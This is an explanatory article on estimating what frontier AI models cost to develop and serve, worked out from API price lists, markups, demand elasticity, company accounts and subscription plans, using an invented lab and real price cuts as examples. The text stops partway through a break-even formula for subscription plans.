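# Inferring the true cost of frontier AI from prices and company accounts

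## What the cost of a frontier model can mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Only a few companies, known as labs, develop such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the largest in the United States, and DeepSeek is among the best known in China. A lab's biggest expense is compute, the computing power used to train models and run them for customers, which comes mostly from AI chips that the lab rents or owns. *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

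Outsiders can look up a lab's prices and, for a few labs, published accounts, but they usually have to infer what a model cost to build or what one answer costs to produce. This is hard partly because "cost" has several meanings, so two people can quote very different figures for the same lab without either being wrong. Forecasters want these numbers because the cost of copying a capability, and of running it, affects how soon other developers will have it and how many people will use it. Regulators want them because some rules single out models by the computing power or money that went into training, and such a rule works only if the figure means the same thing for every developer.

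### How a lab earns and spends money

Labs measure the use of their models in tokens, small units of text or other data (a short English word is often a single token). Software developers connect their programs to a model through an API and pay a published price per million tokens. Most individuals and many offices instead buy a subscription, which has a flat monthly fee and a usage limit. Labs also sell through cloud marketplaces, where companies such as Amazon and Microsoft offer other firms' software to their cloud customers, collect the payment and keep a share. According to Epoch AI, Chinese labs have a wider mix of income, which also includes custom systems for businesses and governments, licence fees, and indirect income from advertising and cloud services.

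The lab pays for serving, also called inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent 40% to 50% of its inference compute in 2025 on free users. The lab also pays for experiments, which include small runs that compare designs, rehearsals for a big run, and runs that fail. Another expense is the final training run, which produces the model the lab releases. Staff, marketing, offices and lawyers make up most of the rest. Staff are paid partly in shares, which cost the lab no cash, but Epoch AI counts them as an expense in its breakdown of lab spending.

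The remaining terms are easier to define using a hypothetical lab that takes in $10 billion and sells 1,000 trillion tokens in one year. That is a billion lots of a million tokens, so each billion dollars in its accounts equals one dollar per million tokens sold.

| | Year's total ($bn) | Per million tokens sold ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 10.00 |
| Serving | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| Experiments | 5.0 | 5.00 |
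| Final training run | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Staff, marketing and other costs | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| All compute (serving, experiments, final run) | 9.5 | 9.50 |
| All costs | 11.5 | 11.50 |

The $10 is an average over everything the lab sells, including subscriptions, so it may not match any price on the lab's website. The gap between the cost of experiments and the cost of the final run is plausible. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. Epoch's high estimates for GPT-4.5, one of the models OpenAI trained that year, are 100,000 chips running for 165 days at $3 per chip-hour. That comes to about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total.

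### Four costs

Serving cost is the compute and delivery cost of producing the tokens that customers use, excluding research and training. For the invented lab it is $4 per million tokens. Comparing this number with the price shows whether one more customer brings in money and how far prices could fall before the lab loses money on each answer. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) gives simple formulas for the computation that training and serving require. Training takes about 6*nd* arithmetic operations, where *n* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *d* is the number of tokens in the training data. Serving takes about 2*nt*, where *t* is the number of tokens sold. Dividing each by the number of operations a dollar buys gives its cost. Only the serving formula contains *t*, so a lab that sells twice as many tokens doubles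 its serving bill but pays nothing more for the training it has already done.

The $4 is itself an average. Providers typically charge a fixed price per token, although the cost of serving a model depends heavily on the task (*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, 2026). *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models serving as a trade-off in which each cost per token has a maximum attainable speed, so the cost of serving a single model can also vary with how fast the provider runs it.

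Development cost is the full cost of creating a model, including experiments, failed runs, the final run, data and staff. It matters to an investor or a government asking what it takes to reach the frontier first. In the invented lab it is $5.5 billion of compute plus the researchers' share of the $2 billion. Counting only the $0.5 billion final run would understate the compute by a factor of eleven.

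People do mistake the cost of one training run for the cost of developing a model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and states that this excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers remove or change one part of a design to see whether it matters. The figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of one successful run, but a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent on developing the model.

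The ratio of total development compute to the final run's compute varies, and there is little evidence on it. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assumed a ratio of 1.2 to 4, based on disclosures by the developers of a few older models. They then added staff costs for four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and found that researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, counting shares as pay. OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests a much higher ratio for compute, though that budget also paid for work on models released later or never released.

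Full cost is serving cost plus a share of development cost and overheads, and it helps show whether a lab can survive at its present prices. For the invented lab it is $11.50 per million tokens, $1.50 more than customers pay. It depends on judgement more than the other three costs do, because somebody has to decide the share. The $11.50 includes all of this year's research spending, spread over this year's tokens, although some of that research is for models the lab has not released yet. Sevilla and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-5 and concluded that there is "no conceptually clean way" to assign part of OpenAI's research budget to it.

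Reproduction cost is what a later developer must spend to match a capability that already exists, and it does not appear in the first lab's accounts. The follower knows the capability is achievable and can read published methods, skip some dead ends and buy better chips. It may therefore spend far less than the leader spent on development, and eventually less than the leader spent on its final training run. A follower that lacks the leader's engineers may also spend more than the cost of the final run alone would suggest. Li (2026), in *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, writes that leading Chinese models may cost roughly a tenth as much to train as foreign ones. Even if that is right, it is a reproduction cost only if the cheaper models match the capabilities of the more expensive ones and both figures count experiments in the same way.

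### One price, two unknowns

The simplest way to get from a price to a cost is an identity:

price = serving cost × (1 + markup)

The markup is the difference between the price and the serving cost, as a percentage of the serving cost. The invented lab charges $10 for something that costs it $4 to serve, so its markup is 150%. An outsider sees only the $10, which is also consistent with a serving cost of $8 and a markup of 25%, or with a serving cost of $12.50 and a markup of minus 20%, in which case the lab loses money on every token. An observer cannot work out the serving cost from the price, even by watching it for longer, without also knowing something about the markup.

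One theoretical way to estimate the markup is Hao and Merrill's model of a lab with no competitors. Suppose the most any buyer would pay is $16 per million tokens and demand rises linearly as the price falls. The lab then maximizes profit by selling until the revenue from one more token equals the cost of serving it, which in their formulas puts the price midway between $16 and the serving cost. If serving costs $4, the price is $10. If chips become twice as cost-efficient and serving costs $2, the price falls to $9, so halving the cost lowers the price by only a tenth.

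That calculation does not include training cost. Once the model exists, the lab has already spent that money, and the best price depends only on demand and serving cost. In this setting, the price of a token therefore gives no direct information about what the model cost to develop. Real labs have rivals, which pushes markups down, and a lab may temporarily price below serving cost to win customers. Both make the markup harder to estimate from outside.

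### What accounts add, and what they leave to choice

Company accounts can supply the missing equation. Accountants separate the cost of revenue, meaning what the company spends directly on delivering what it sold, from operating costs such as research, marketing and administration. For a lab, cost of revenue is mostly serving compute, with some customer support. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after cost of revenue. The invented lab keeps $6 billion of its $10 billion in revenue, so its gross margin is 60%. Markup divides the gap between price and cost by the cost instead of the price, so the same lab's markup is 150%. An outsider who knows the average price and the gross margin can calculate the $4 cost.

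The same lab then spends $7.5 billion on experiments, the final run and everything else, and ends the year with a $1.5 billion loss. It therefore sells below cost if cost means full cost, but far above cost if cost means serving cost. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) warns that today's "AI subsidies" will end, while a post on the forum LessWrong is titled *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*. Claims like these seem to contradict each other, but for a lab with these accounts they would not.

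A published gross margin also depends on how the lab allocates shared costs. Suppose the invented lab spends $1.5 billion of its serving costs on free users. If it counts free use as a cost of delivering its product, its gross margin is 60%. If it counts free use as marketing, the margin rises to 75%, but its overall loss is still $1.5 billion. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's reported marketing spending included some of the compute for free users, because that would explain why the figure for half of 2025 was so much larger than the figure for all of 2024.

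Revenue has a similar problem. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud marketplace, the cloud company keeps $20, and the lab spends $40 on serving. A lab that reports gross records $100 of revenue and can book the $20 as a selling expense, for a gross margin of 60%. A lab that reports net records $80 of revenue, for a gross margin of 50%. Either way, the lab has $40 left. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* criticizes Anthropic's gross reporting for inflating its headline revenue relative to companies that report net.

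Timing matters more than either. Expensing a cost means recording all of it in the period when the company incurs it, while amortising it means spreading it over the period or output it serves. If the invented lab expenses its $5 billion of experiments, it reports a loss of $1.5 billion. If it amortises them over two years, it records $2.5 billion this year and the rest next year, so it reports a profit of $1 billion this year, though it has spent the same amount of cash. OpenAI's 2024 figures showed $1 billion of research compute amortised over "multiple years", and Epoch AI, guessing at two years, took the actual spending to be $2 billion.

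Depreciation, the amortisation of physical equipment such as chips, spreads its cost over an assumed useful life. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the final training run used up only about $40 million of hardware value and energy, because the chips could be used for years afterward. They recommend the smaller figure for studying the economics of training and deploying models over time, and the larger one for judging how much capital a newcomer needs.

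Depreciation also affects serving cost. If $3 billion of the hypothetical lab's $4 billion serving cost were depreciation on its own chips over four years, assuming a six-year life instead would cut the depreciation to $2 billion and raise the gross margin from 60% to 70%, with no change in the chips or their workload. A lab that rents its chips leaves this assumption to the cloud company but also pays the cloud company's margin. Cottier and colleagues' estimates of training cost were about twice as high on average when they used public cloud rental prices as when they used hardware and energy costs.

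## What API prices reveal, and how strategy distorts them

Many outside estimates of a frontier model's cost start from its API price, the easiest number about the model to look up. They also need the markup, and most of the evidence on it comes from what a lab charges different customers and how it changes prices after launch.

### What is on a price list

Labs usually charge one rate for input tokens, the text a customer sends, and a higher one for output tokens, the text the model writes. The model can read its whole input in one pass but has to write its answer one token at a time, which takes more chip time per token. Labs increasingly discount cached input, which is text they have already processed and whose calculations they have kept. Software agents, for example, resend the whole conversation with every new step, and the lab doesn't need to redo its calculations on the earlier text.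 Labs also charge less for requests that can wait and more for urgent ones.

OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) give the following rates for two successive OpenAI flagships, in dollars per million tokens.

| | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 10.00 | 8.00 |
| Cached input | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Writing to the cache | 12.50 | 10.00 |
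| Output | 50.00 | 40.00 |
| Batch input / output | 5.00 / 25.00 | 4.00 / 20.00 |
| Fast mode input / output | 20.00 / 100.00 | 16.00 / 80.00 |

In batch mode, customers submit many requests at once and collect the answers later. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also began selling two slower services, priced 30% below standard for a two-hour window and 40% below for an eight-hour window. These discounts work like off-peak rates, because OpenAI can run the jobs whenever it has free chips. Requests with more than 272,000 input tokens are charged twice the standard price for input and 1.5 times the standard price for output.

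The average price a customer pays per token depends on the mix of new input, cached input and output. Suppose a coding agent sends GPT-6 Astra 100,000 tokens, 90,000 of them cached, and gets 2,000 back. Ignoring the charge for cache writes, that costs 10 cents for the new input, 9 cents for the cached input and 10 cents for the output. The total is 29 cents, or $2.84 per million tokens. A person who sends a 1,000-token question and gets a 1,000-token answer pays 6 cents, or $30 per million. So average revenue per token, the number to compare with a lab's accounts, can differ tenfold between customers who pay the same list prices. On GPT-6.2 Astra the agent's request costs 19.6 cents, a third less, although the headline prices fell by only a fifth.

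Other labs' price lists have much the same structure. In June 2025, Anthropic charged $3 for input and $15 for output on Claude Sonnet 4, and five times those prices on the larger Claude Opus 4 (Willison, 2025). Google charged $1.25 and $10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or $2.50 and $15 when the prompt ran past 200,000 tokens. Output cost five times as much as input at Anthropic and six to eight times as much at Google. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) collected the prices of several hundred models and found a median output-to-input price ratio of three, with higher ratios for more capable models.

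Cost may explain some of this variation, but the fractions on OpenAI's *Pricing* page are suspiciously round. The batch discount is exactly 50% on nearly every model, from one priced at 5 cents per million input tokens to one priced at $150, and batching probably doesn't save the same share of cost on all of them. Cached input was priced at 50% of the normal input rate on GPT-4o, 25% on GPT-4.1 and 10% on GPT-5, and is priced at 5% on GPT-6.2 Astra. These look like pricing decisions, so price ratios are poor evidence for cost ratios.

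### The markup rule

Economists have a standard formula for the margin of a seller that can set its own price. Let *p* be the price, *c* the serving cost per token and *q* the number of tokens customers buy, which falls as *p* rises. Profit is (*p* − *c*) × *q*. A slightly higher price earns more on every token the lab still sells, but loses the margin on the tokens customers stop buying. At the most profitable price the two effects cancel, so *q* + (*p* − *c*) × d*q*/d*p* = 0. Rearranging gives

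(*p* − *c*) / *p* = 1 / *e*

where *e* is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%.

An elasticity of 2 implies that half the price is margin, so a token that sells for $10 costs $5 to serve. An elasticity of 1.25 implies a margin of 80%, so the same token costs $2. This fairly small difference in elasticity changes the inferred cost by a factor of 2.5. For elasticities of 1 or less, the rule has no solution because the lab could always earn more by raising its price.

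The rule matches the earlier example from Hao and Merrill's model. With no buyer willing to pay more than $16, the elasticity at the best price of $10 is 10/6, or 1.67, and the rule gives a margin of 60%. But elasticity changes with price in that model, which is why halving the serving cost lowered the best price by only a tenth. If demand had a constant elasticity of 2, halving the cost would halve the price. So even someone who knows that a lab's costs have halved can't tell how far its prices should drop without knowing the shape of demand.

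The rule also assumes that the lab wants as much profit as possible now. A lab that expects today's customers to stay for years has a reason to charge them less than the rule implies.

### How customers respond to prices

The most careful estimate of the elasticity comes from Demirer and colleagues, who used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models. Many companies there host the same open-weight models (models with published parameters, which anyone with enough chips can run) and charge different prices. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model on the same day, adjusted for lasting differences between hosts, and measured how much business a host gained when it was cheaper. From 32,539 daily observations, they estimated an elasticity of 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22. Without these adjustments the estimate was 0.55, because better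 models are both more expensive and more popular.

With an elasticity of 1.11, the markup rule gives a margin of 90%, or a price ten times the cost. A margin that high is hard to believe for companies that all sell the same model, in some cases against twenty rivals. Statistical uncertainty alone means the elasticity could be anywhere from about 0.7, where the rule has no solution, to about 1.5, where it gives a margin of 65%. OpenRouter's software also picks the host for many customers, partly by price, so the estimate reflects its routing rules as well as customers' preferences.

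The larger problem is that the 1.11 elasticity measures how usage responds to price from one day to the next, and firms need longer to start new projects or rewrite their software. Demirer and colleagues say the response over years could be much larger. A host that sets its price with next year in mind faces that larger elasticity, so the rule gives a smaller margin.

The estimate doesn't cover the frontier labs' closed models, since those cost nearly the same wherever a customer buys them. For those models, the useful evidence is on how users switch between models. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) followed three releases on OpenRouter in early 2025 and found that demand for an improved model settled within a few weeks. Some releases took their users from existing models, and others enlarged the market. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as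 much as use of the new model rose, according to Demirer and colleagues, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely moved. Google's cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, seems to have brought in new demand. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop for economists, states more generally that a new model rarely draws its demand from another lab's users.

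A lab can charge more when customers don't switch models, and many customers don't. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, more than half of the firms in Demirer and colleagues' data used only one model in a given month, and most of those that used several sent over 90% of their tokens to one. Open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but accounted for only a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall. It finds that companies pay high prices for critical work while hobbyists favor cheaper models.

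Customers don't stay with one model for long, though. None of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February. This is consistent with frontier models starting with a substantial markup that shrinks as rivals and successors appear, but it doesn't show how large the markup is. OpenRouter is also an unusual sample, since its customers are mostly app developers and start-ups, and nearly half of recent use was programming.

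Closed models' prices rarely change after launch. Demirer and colleagues found a price change in 1.8% of weekly observations for closed models and 5.5% for open-weight ones. Weighted by use, the figures are 0.9% and 10.5%. Better software and chips keep lowering the cost of running a model, so the markup on a closed model probably grows until the lab cuts the price or replaces the model. A launch price may therefore be a fair guide to cost at launch but a bad one a year later.

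### When a discount puts a ceiling on cost

Even without an elasticity, a price can put an upper limit on cost. If a lab refuses to sell at a loss, its serving cost is at most the lowest price at which it regularly sells. GPT-6 Astra's batch rates of $5 and $25 would then be upper limits on the cost of serving it in batches. If ordinary requests cost no more to serve than batch requests, the margin on them would be at least 50%.

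That last condition may well fail, because OpenAI can pack batch jobs tightly onto its chips, while requests that need an answer within seconds are harder to fit in. The ceiling also applies to the whole bill for a typical job, not to each line, since a lab could lose a little money on input and make it up on output.

Idle chips weaken the argument further. In the variant of the invented lab where depreciation on its own chips makes up $3 of the $4 serving cost, another million tokens costs only the remaining $1 if some of those chips would otherwise be idle. The lab can sell those tokens for $2, half its average serving cost, and be $1 better off. A batch price is therefore a ceiling on the extra cost of one more job at a quiet time, and it does not show whether the lab recovers the cost of its chips.

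Sellers also sometimes lose money on purpose. Before the official release of GPT-4.1, OpenAI let OpenRouter's customers use it free under the name Optimus Alpha, though it still cost money to serve. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, described the cut in GPT-5.6 Sol's price to $4 and $20 as promotional and guaranteed it for only three months (*Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026). A lab can bear a loss for three months much more easily than for three years, so a discounted price can serve as a ceiling on cost only if it lasts.

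Price wars cause the same difficulty on a larger scale. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's new GPT-4o cost $5. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a statistical study of token prices, credits DeepSeek with setting off cross-border price competition. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du argues that reasoning can't be inherently expensive, because otherwise no firm could profitably charge so little. This holds only if DeepSeek made a profit at $0.55, and a company fighting for market share might not. Independent hosts have no model of their own to promote, so their prices are better evidence of whether such a low price is profitable.

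### When chips are scarce

Shortages push prices the other way. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) described demand for models as growing faster than capacity. A lab in that position can't serve everyone who would pay its preferred price. It can make customers wait, limit their usage, or raise the price until demand falls to what its chips can serve.

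The linear example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose customers buy nothing at $16 and 100 trillion more tokens for each dollar the price falls below that, so they buy 600 trillion at the most profitable price, $10. If the lab only has chips for 400 trillion, it will charge $12, although serving still costs $4. An outsider who knows the demand curve perfectly will calculate an elasticity of 3 at that price, apply the markup rule, get a margin of one third and conclude that serving costs $8, twice the true figure.

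The $8 is the extra revenue the lab would earn from having capacity for another million tokens, after allowing for the lower price needed to sell them. It measures the value of scarce chips, so it would fall back to $4 once the lab had enough new capacity, even if the technology did not improve.

Extra charges for speed are hard to interpret for the same reason. Fast mode makes GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Some premium makes sense on cost grounds, because faster service generally means that fewer customers share a chip, as in Erdil's model of serving. TrustList's page on GPT-6.2 Astra also lists an "ultrafast" service at three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times from 1 March. The cost of running it is unlikely to double on that date, so either the earlier price is an introductory offer, or the later one is meant to limit demand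 to what a small number of fast machines can serve, or both.

OpenAI's list price for a million input tokens on its flagship model has risen from $1.25 for GPT-5 to $1.75 for GPT-5.2, $2.50 for GPT-5.4, $5 for GPT-5.5 and $10 for GPT-6 Astra. Bigger models would produce this pattern, but so would a chip shortage or customers' willingness to pay more for better models. Prices alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

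### Different prices for nearly the same model

Sellers often earn more by charging each group of customers as much as it is willing to pay, and OpenAI's price list has several likely examples. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o costs $5 for input and $15 for output, while the current version costs $2.50 and $10. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 still costs $30 and $60, and its input price is 150 times that of the far newer GPT-5.6 Luna. People who still buy GPT-4 have presumably built and tested software around it and would rather pay more than switch. Higher costs could explain some of the difference, since chips reserved for a model few people use are often idle, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

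OpenAI also sells a cybersecurity variant, GPT-5.6-cyber, at $12.50 and $75. That is two and a half times the launch price of GPT-5.6 Sol and more than three times its promotional price. If the variant is about the same size as Sol, most of the gap is markup, though some may cover the cost of vetting customers. By contrast, OpenAI said that its "pro" model o3-pro uses more compute than o3, so higher costs probably explain at least part of its price, which is ten times o3's.

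Large customers may not pay list prices. The Information's *Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* (2026), a summary of a news podcast, mentions that Anthropic was moving Amazon to per-token pricing, which would raise Amazon's costs.

Two theoretical papers by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin work out the best contracts. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a lab should offer a menu of fixed fees combined with per-token prices, with higher markups for more intensive users. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* describes contracts in which a customer commits to spend a certain amount and then divides it among types of token, each priced at marginal cost (the cost of one more token). Under such contracts, relative token prices would match relative serving costs, and the profit would come from the commitment. Public list prices, which require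 no commitment, may not match relative serving costs.

Rivals' prices also influence what a lab charges. According to the trade publication Forkast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 at $10 and $50, the prices Anthropic had set for Claude Fable 5.1 a few days earlier. Two labs with different models and different chip contracts would be very unlikely to arrive at the same pair of round numbers by adding up their costs.

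### What price trends hold constant

Price trends may be more informative than single prices, which are hard to interpret. Du's March 2026 study tries to measure the trend. It combines OpenRouter's prices for 318 models on one day that month, Epoch AI's records of 3,237 models, and 62 launch prices and later price changes that Du compiled by hand, going back to GPT-3 in 2020. The study divides models into an economy tier (below $0.50 per million input tokens), a middle tier ($0.50 to $5) and a flagship tier (above $5), and fits a curve to each, assuming a constant percentage rate of decline.

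Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, though the fitted curves explained only 19% and 31% of the variation. The fitted half-life for flagships was 3.59 years, but that curve explained only 3% of the variation, so Du concludes that flagship prices follow no steady decline.

If price defines the tiers, a model that becomes cheap enough drops out of its tier, and the trend misses some of the fall in prices. But Du doesn't seem to have applied the price limits strictly. The study's typical middle-tier sequence starts with GPT-4 at $30, which the definitions count as a flagship, and the fitted middle-tier curve starts at about $61, twelve times the tier's upper limit. So the half-lives describe the prices of loosely defined groups of products whose quality improved a great deal over the period.

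Du also reports that reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much as other models on average. This is the mean of four quarterly ratios: 83.3, 18.8, 0.51 and 23.4. Without the first, the mean is 14. The first ratio compares $15 for reasoning models with $0.18 for other models, which is what a small model costs. On OpenAI's own list, o1 costs six times as much as GPT-4o. Demirer and colleagues, who compared models with similar benchmark scores, found no significant difference in price per token between reasoning and other models. Reasoning models do write many more tokens per answer, so an answer can cost much more even at the same price per token.

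To hold quality constant, Demirer and colleagues grouped models by their score on a composite of eight benchmarks and followed the lowest price in each group. The price of a model in GPT-4's class fell about a thousandfold in two years, whereas a price that halves every 1.10 years falls only 3.5-fold in that time. Epoch AI also held quality constant in its 2025 analysis of price trends, by following the cheapest model to reach a given score on a given benchmark. It found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

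| Measure | What it holds constant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Du, economy tier | Rough market segment | Halves every 1.10 years |
| Du, middle tier | Rough market segment | Halves every 1.55 years |
| Du, flagship tier | Rough market segment | No steady fall |
| Demirer and colleagues, cheapest model in GPT-4's class | Benchmark score | About 1,000-fold in two years |
| Epoch AI, cheapest model at a given score | Benchmark score | 9-fold to 900-fold a year |
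| Demirer and colleagues, average price paid in 2025 | Nothing | Roughly flat |

These results are compatible because the price of a given level of ability falls very quickly, but customers keep moving to better models and still pay about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens.

None of the rows shows a trend in serving cost. The cheapest model that now matches GPT-4 is a different and probably much smaller one, and its seller may accept a thinner margin than OpenAI did in 2023. The lowest price in each group also comes from whichever company is pricing most aggressively at the time. Benchmark scores may also overstate newer models' abilities if their training data included some of the questions.

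Du attributes practically all of the decline to better software and model design, and almost none to better chips. That conclusion comes from a residual, the part of the change that the measured inputs don't explain. Because Du observed prices and not serving costs, the residual would also include any fall in markups. Markups probably did fall, since Du also finds that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in three years.

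Du's search for a turning point has a similar weakness. The strongest break in the price series is in May 2024, with a reported p-value of 0.005, and Du reads it as the moment when competition replaced technology as the main driver. That p-value would be right if Du had chosen the date in advance, but Du tried every date and kept the best one. By the usual critical values for such a search, the test statistic of 5.74 is just short of significance at the 5% level. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 also both came out in May 2024, so technology and competition changed together.

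Du also tested whether prices track training cost. Across 18 models, a 1% higher training cost went with a 0.43% higher price, though the relationship was only borderline significant and explained about a fifth of the variation. This doesn't show that labs pass on their training costs, because models that are expensive to train also tend to be larger, cost more to serve and appeal more to buyers. The estimate is also not much use for inferring training cost from price. Taken at face value, it implies that the 63-fold difference Du cites between the training costs of GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 would correspond to only a sixfold difference in price, which an ordinary difference in markup could hide or double.

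### Price cuts on an unchanged model

The clearest evidence comes when a lab changes a model's price without changing the model. Quality is constant, so the new price must reflect a change in serving cost, markup, or both.

On 10 June 2025, two months after launch, OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80%, from $10 and $40 to $2 and $8. LatestLY's *OpenAI o3 Model Price Reduced by 80%* (2025) reproduces the company's explanation: "We optimized our inference stack that serves o3. Same exact model—just cheaper." Some customers suspected that OpenAI had quantized the model, storing its parameters, or weights, less precisely to save computation. Willison (2025) quotes a comment in which Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, denied this and said the weights were the same.

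The cut also had an obvious commercial reason. Neowin's *OpenAI slashes o3 price by 80%* (2025) pointed out that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro offered nearly the same performance at a quarter of the cost. The new price also matched that of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that doesn't do the extra reasoning. Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud, applied the new o3 price there from 1 June (Microsoft, 2025). If OpenAI's savings were the whole explanation, Microsoft must have either had the improved software too or accepted a lower margin.

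Suppose o3's new price of $2 per million input tokens covers its new serving cost. If the serving cost didn't change, the old price of $10 included a margin of at least 80%. (The same holds for output, since both prices fell by the same share.) If OpenAI halved the serving cost, the old cost was at most $4 and the old margin at least 60%, so the lower cost explains at most $2 of the $8 price cut and a lower margin explains the rest. The old price could have included no margin only if the serving cost fell by at least 80%.

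o3's original price probably included a large margin, and most of the cut probably came out of that margin, unless OpenAI was willing to lose money on the model after June. Software could conceivably have cut the cost of serving o3 fivefold in two months, because a lab may launch a new model before it has finished tuning the system that serves it. But that saving would be much larger than those for which OpenAI has since given figures.

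The GPT-5.6 family is a second case, with better information on cost. On 26 June 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's launch prices as $5 and $30 for Sol, the largest model, $2.50 and $15 for Terra, and $1 and $6 for Luna, the smallest. On 30 July, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, and presented them as passing on efficiency gains. The measured gains were a 20% reduction in serving cost, from rewriting the low-level code that runs on the chips, and a rise of more than 15% in the efficiency of token generation. Together they might lower the cost by about 30%.

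That would be more than enough to explain Terra's new price, but it falls far short of explaining Luna's. If Luna's serving cost fell by 30% and OpenAI still covers it, Luna originally cost at most 29 cents per million input tokens to serve, against a price of $1. The saving would then explain at most 9 cents of the 80-cent price cut. OpenAI also mentioned other improvements without giving figures, including better distribution of work among its machines, so the true saving could be larger. According to The Information's summary, the company's internal optimisations cut the cost of running models by more than half. Even if Luna's cost halved, the saving would explain at most 20 of the 80 cents.

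Competition is the more likely reason. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) connected the cuts to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. The cut would also have been a poor way to raise profits quickly if Luna's customers respond like those in Demirer and colleagues' data. With an elasticity of 1.11, an 80% price cut increases sales about sixfold but revenue by only about a fifth. With a 30% lower serving cost, the cut raises profit only if serving had taken less than about 6% of the original price. OpenAI must have expected a much stronger response over time, or else accepted lower profits to keep customers away from rivals. If it now sells Luna below cost to keep them, the bounds on Luna's old cost no longer hold, but the cut is still strategic.

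The timing of price changes follows costs only loosely. Sol's token generation had become more efficient by the end of July, but OpenAI didn't cut its price until 21 August. The cut was 20% for input and a third for output, and OpenAI called the new price promotional. GPT-5.5 still cost $5 for input and $30 for output in September, more than two months after The Information had reported that OpenAI's cost of running models had more than halved. If those savings extended to GPT-5.5, its margin grew.

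## What subscription plans and usage limits reveal

Unlike a price list, a subscription doesn't set a price per token. Subscribers pay the same fee whether they use a thousand tokens a month or a billion, so a lab's revenue per token depends on their total usage, which only the lab knows. Outsiders see the fee, the usage limits and occasional remarks by executives.

### Light users pay for heavy ones

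Consider a $200 monthly plan on which 5% of subscribers each consume $2,000 of serving cost and the other 95% consume $60. The average cost per subscriber is

0.05 × $2,000 + 0.95 × $60 = $157

The provider keeps an average of $43 a month per subscriber, a gross margin of 21.5%, even though it loses $1,800 a month on each heavy user. Heavy users make up 5% of subscribers and account for almost two thirds of the cost.

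The plan's profit depends heavily on the share of heavy users. It breaks even when they make up 7.2% of subscribers, and at 10% the average cost per subscriber is $254. If they make up 5% and the provider cuts them off at $1,000, the average falls to $107 and the margin per subscriber more than doubles. Knowing that the typical subscriber uses $60 therefore isn't enough to tell whether the plan makes money.

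Raising the fee may not make a money-losing plan profitable. Suppose heavy users have reached 10% of subscribers and the provider charges $260 to cover the average cost of $254. Light users are the most likely to cancel. If a third of them leave, heavy users become one in seven subscribers and the average cost rises to $337. This may be partly why Anthropic has kept its fees for heavy users at $100 and $200 while repeatedly changing the limits.

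### Comparing the fee with API prices

People who argue that labs subsidise these plans usually start from what the same tokens would cost through the API. According to TechSpot, the research firm SemiAnalysis published results in June 2026 from running long coding tasks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans until it reached the weekly limits. At API prices, a month of full use came to about $14,000 on ChatGPT Pro 20x and $8,000 on Claude Max 20x, which each cost $200 a month. DSHR's Blog (2026) concluded that OpenAI was subsidising customers by up to 70 times and Anthropic by up to 40 times, assuming that the API prices weren't subsidised too.

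That comparison sets the fee against another price. To get the cost, divide the API value of the tokens by one plus the markup. The plan breaks even when the result equals the fee, so

break-even markup = (usage at API prices ÷ fee) − 1

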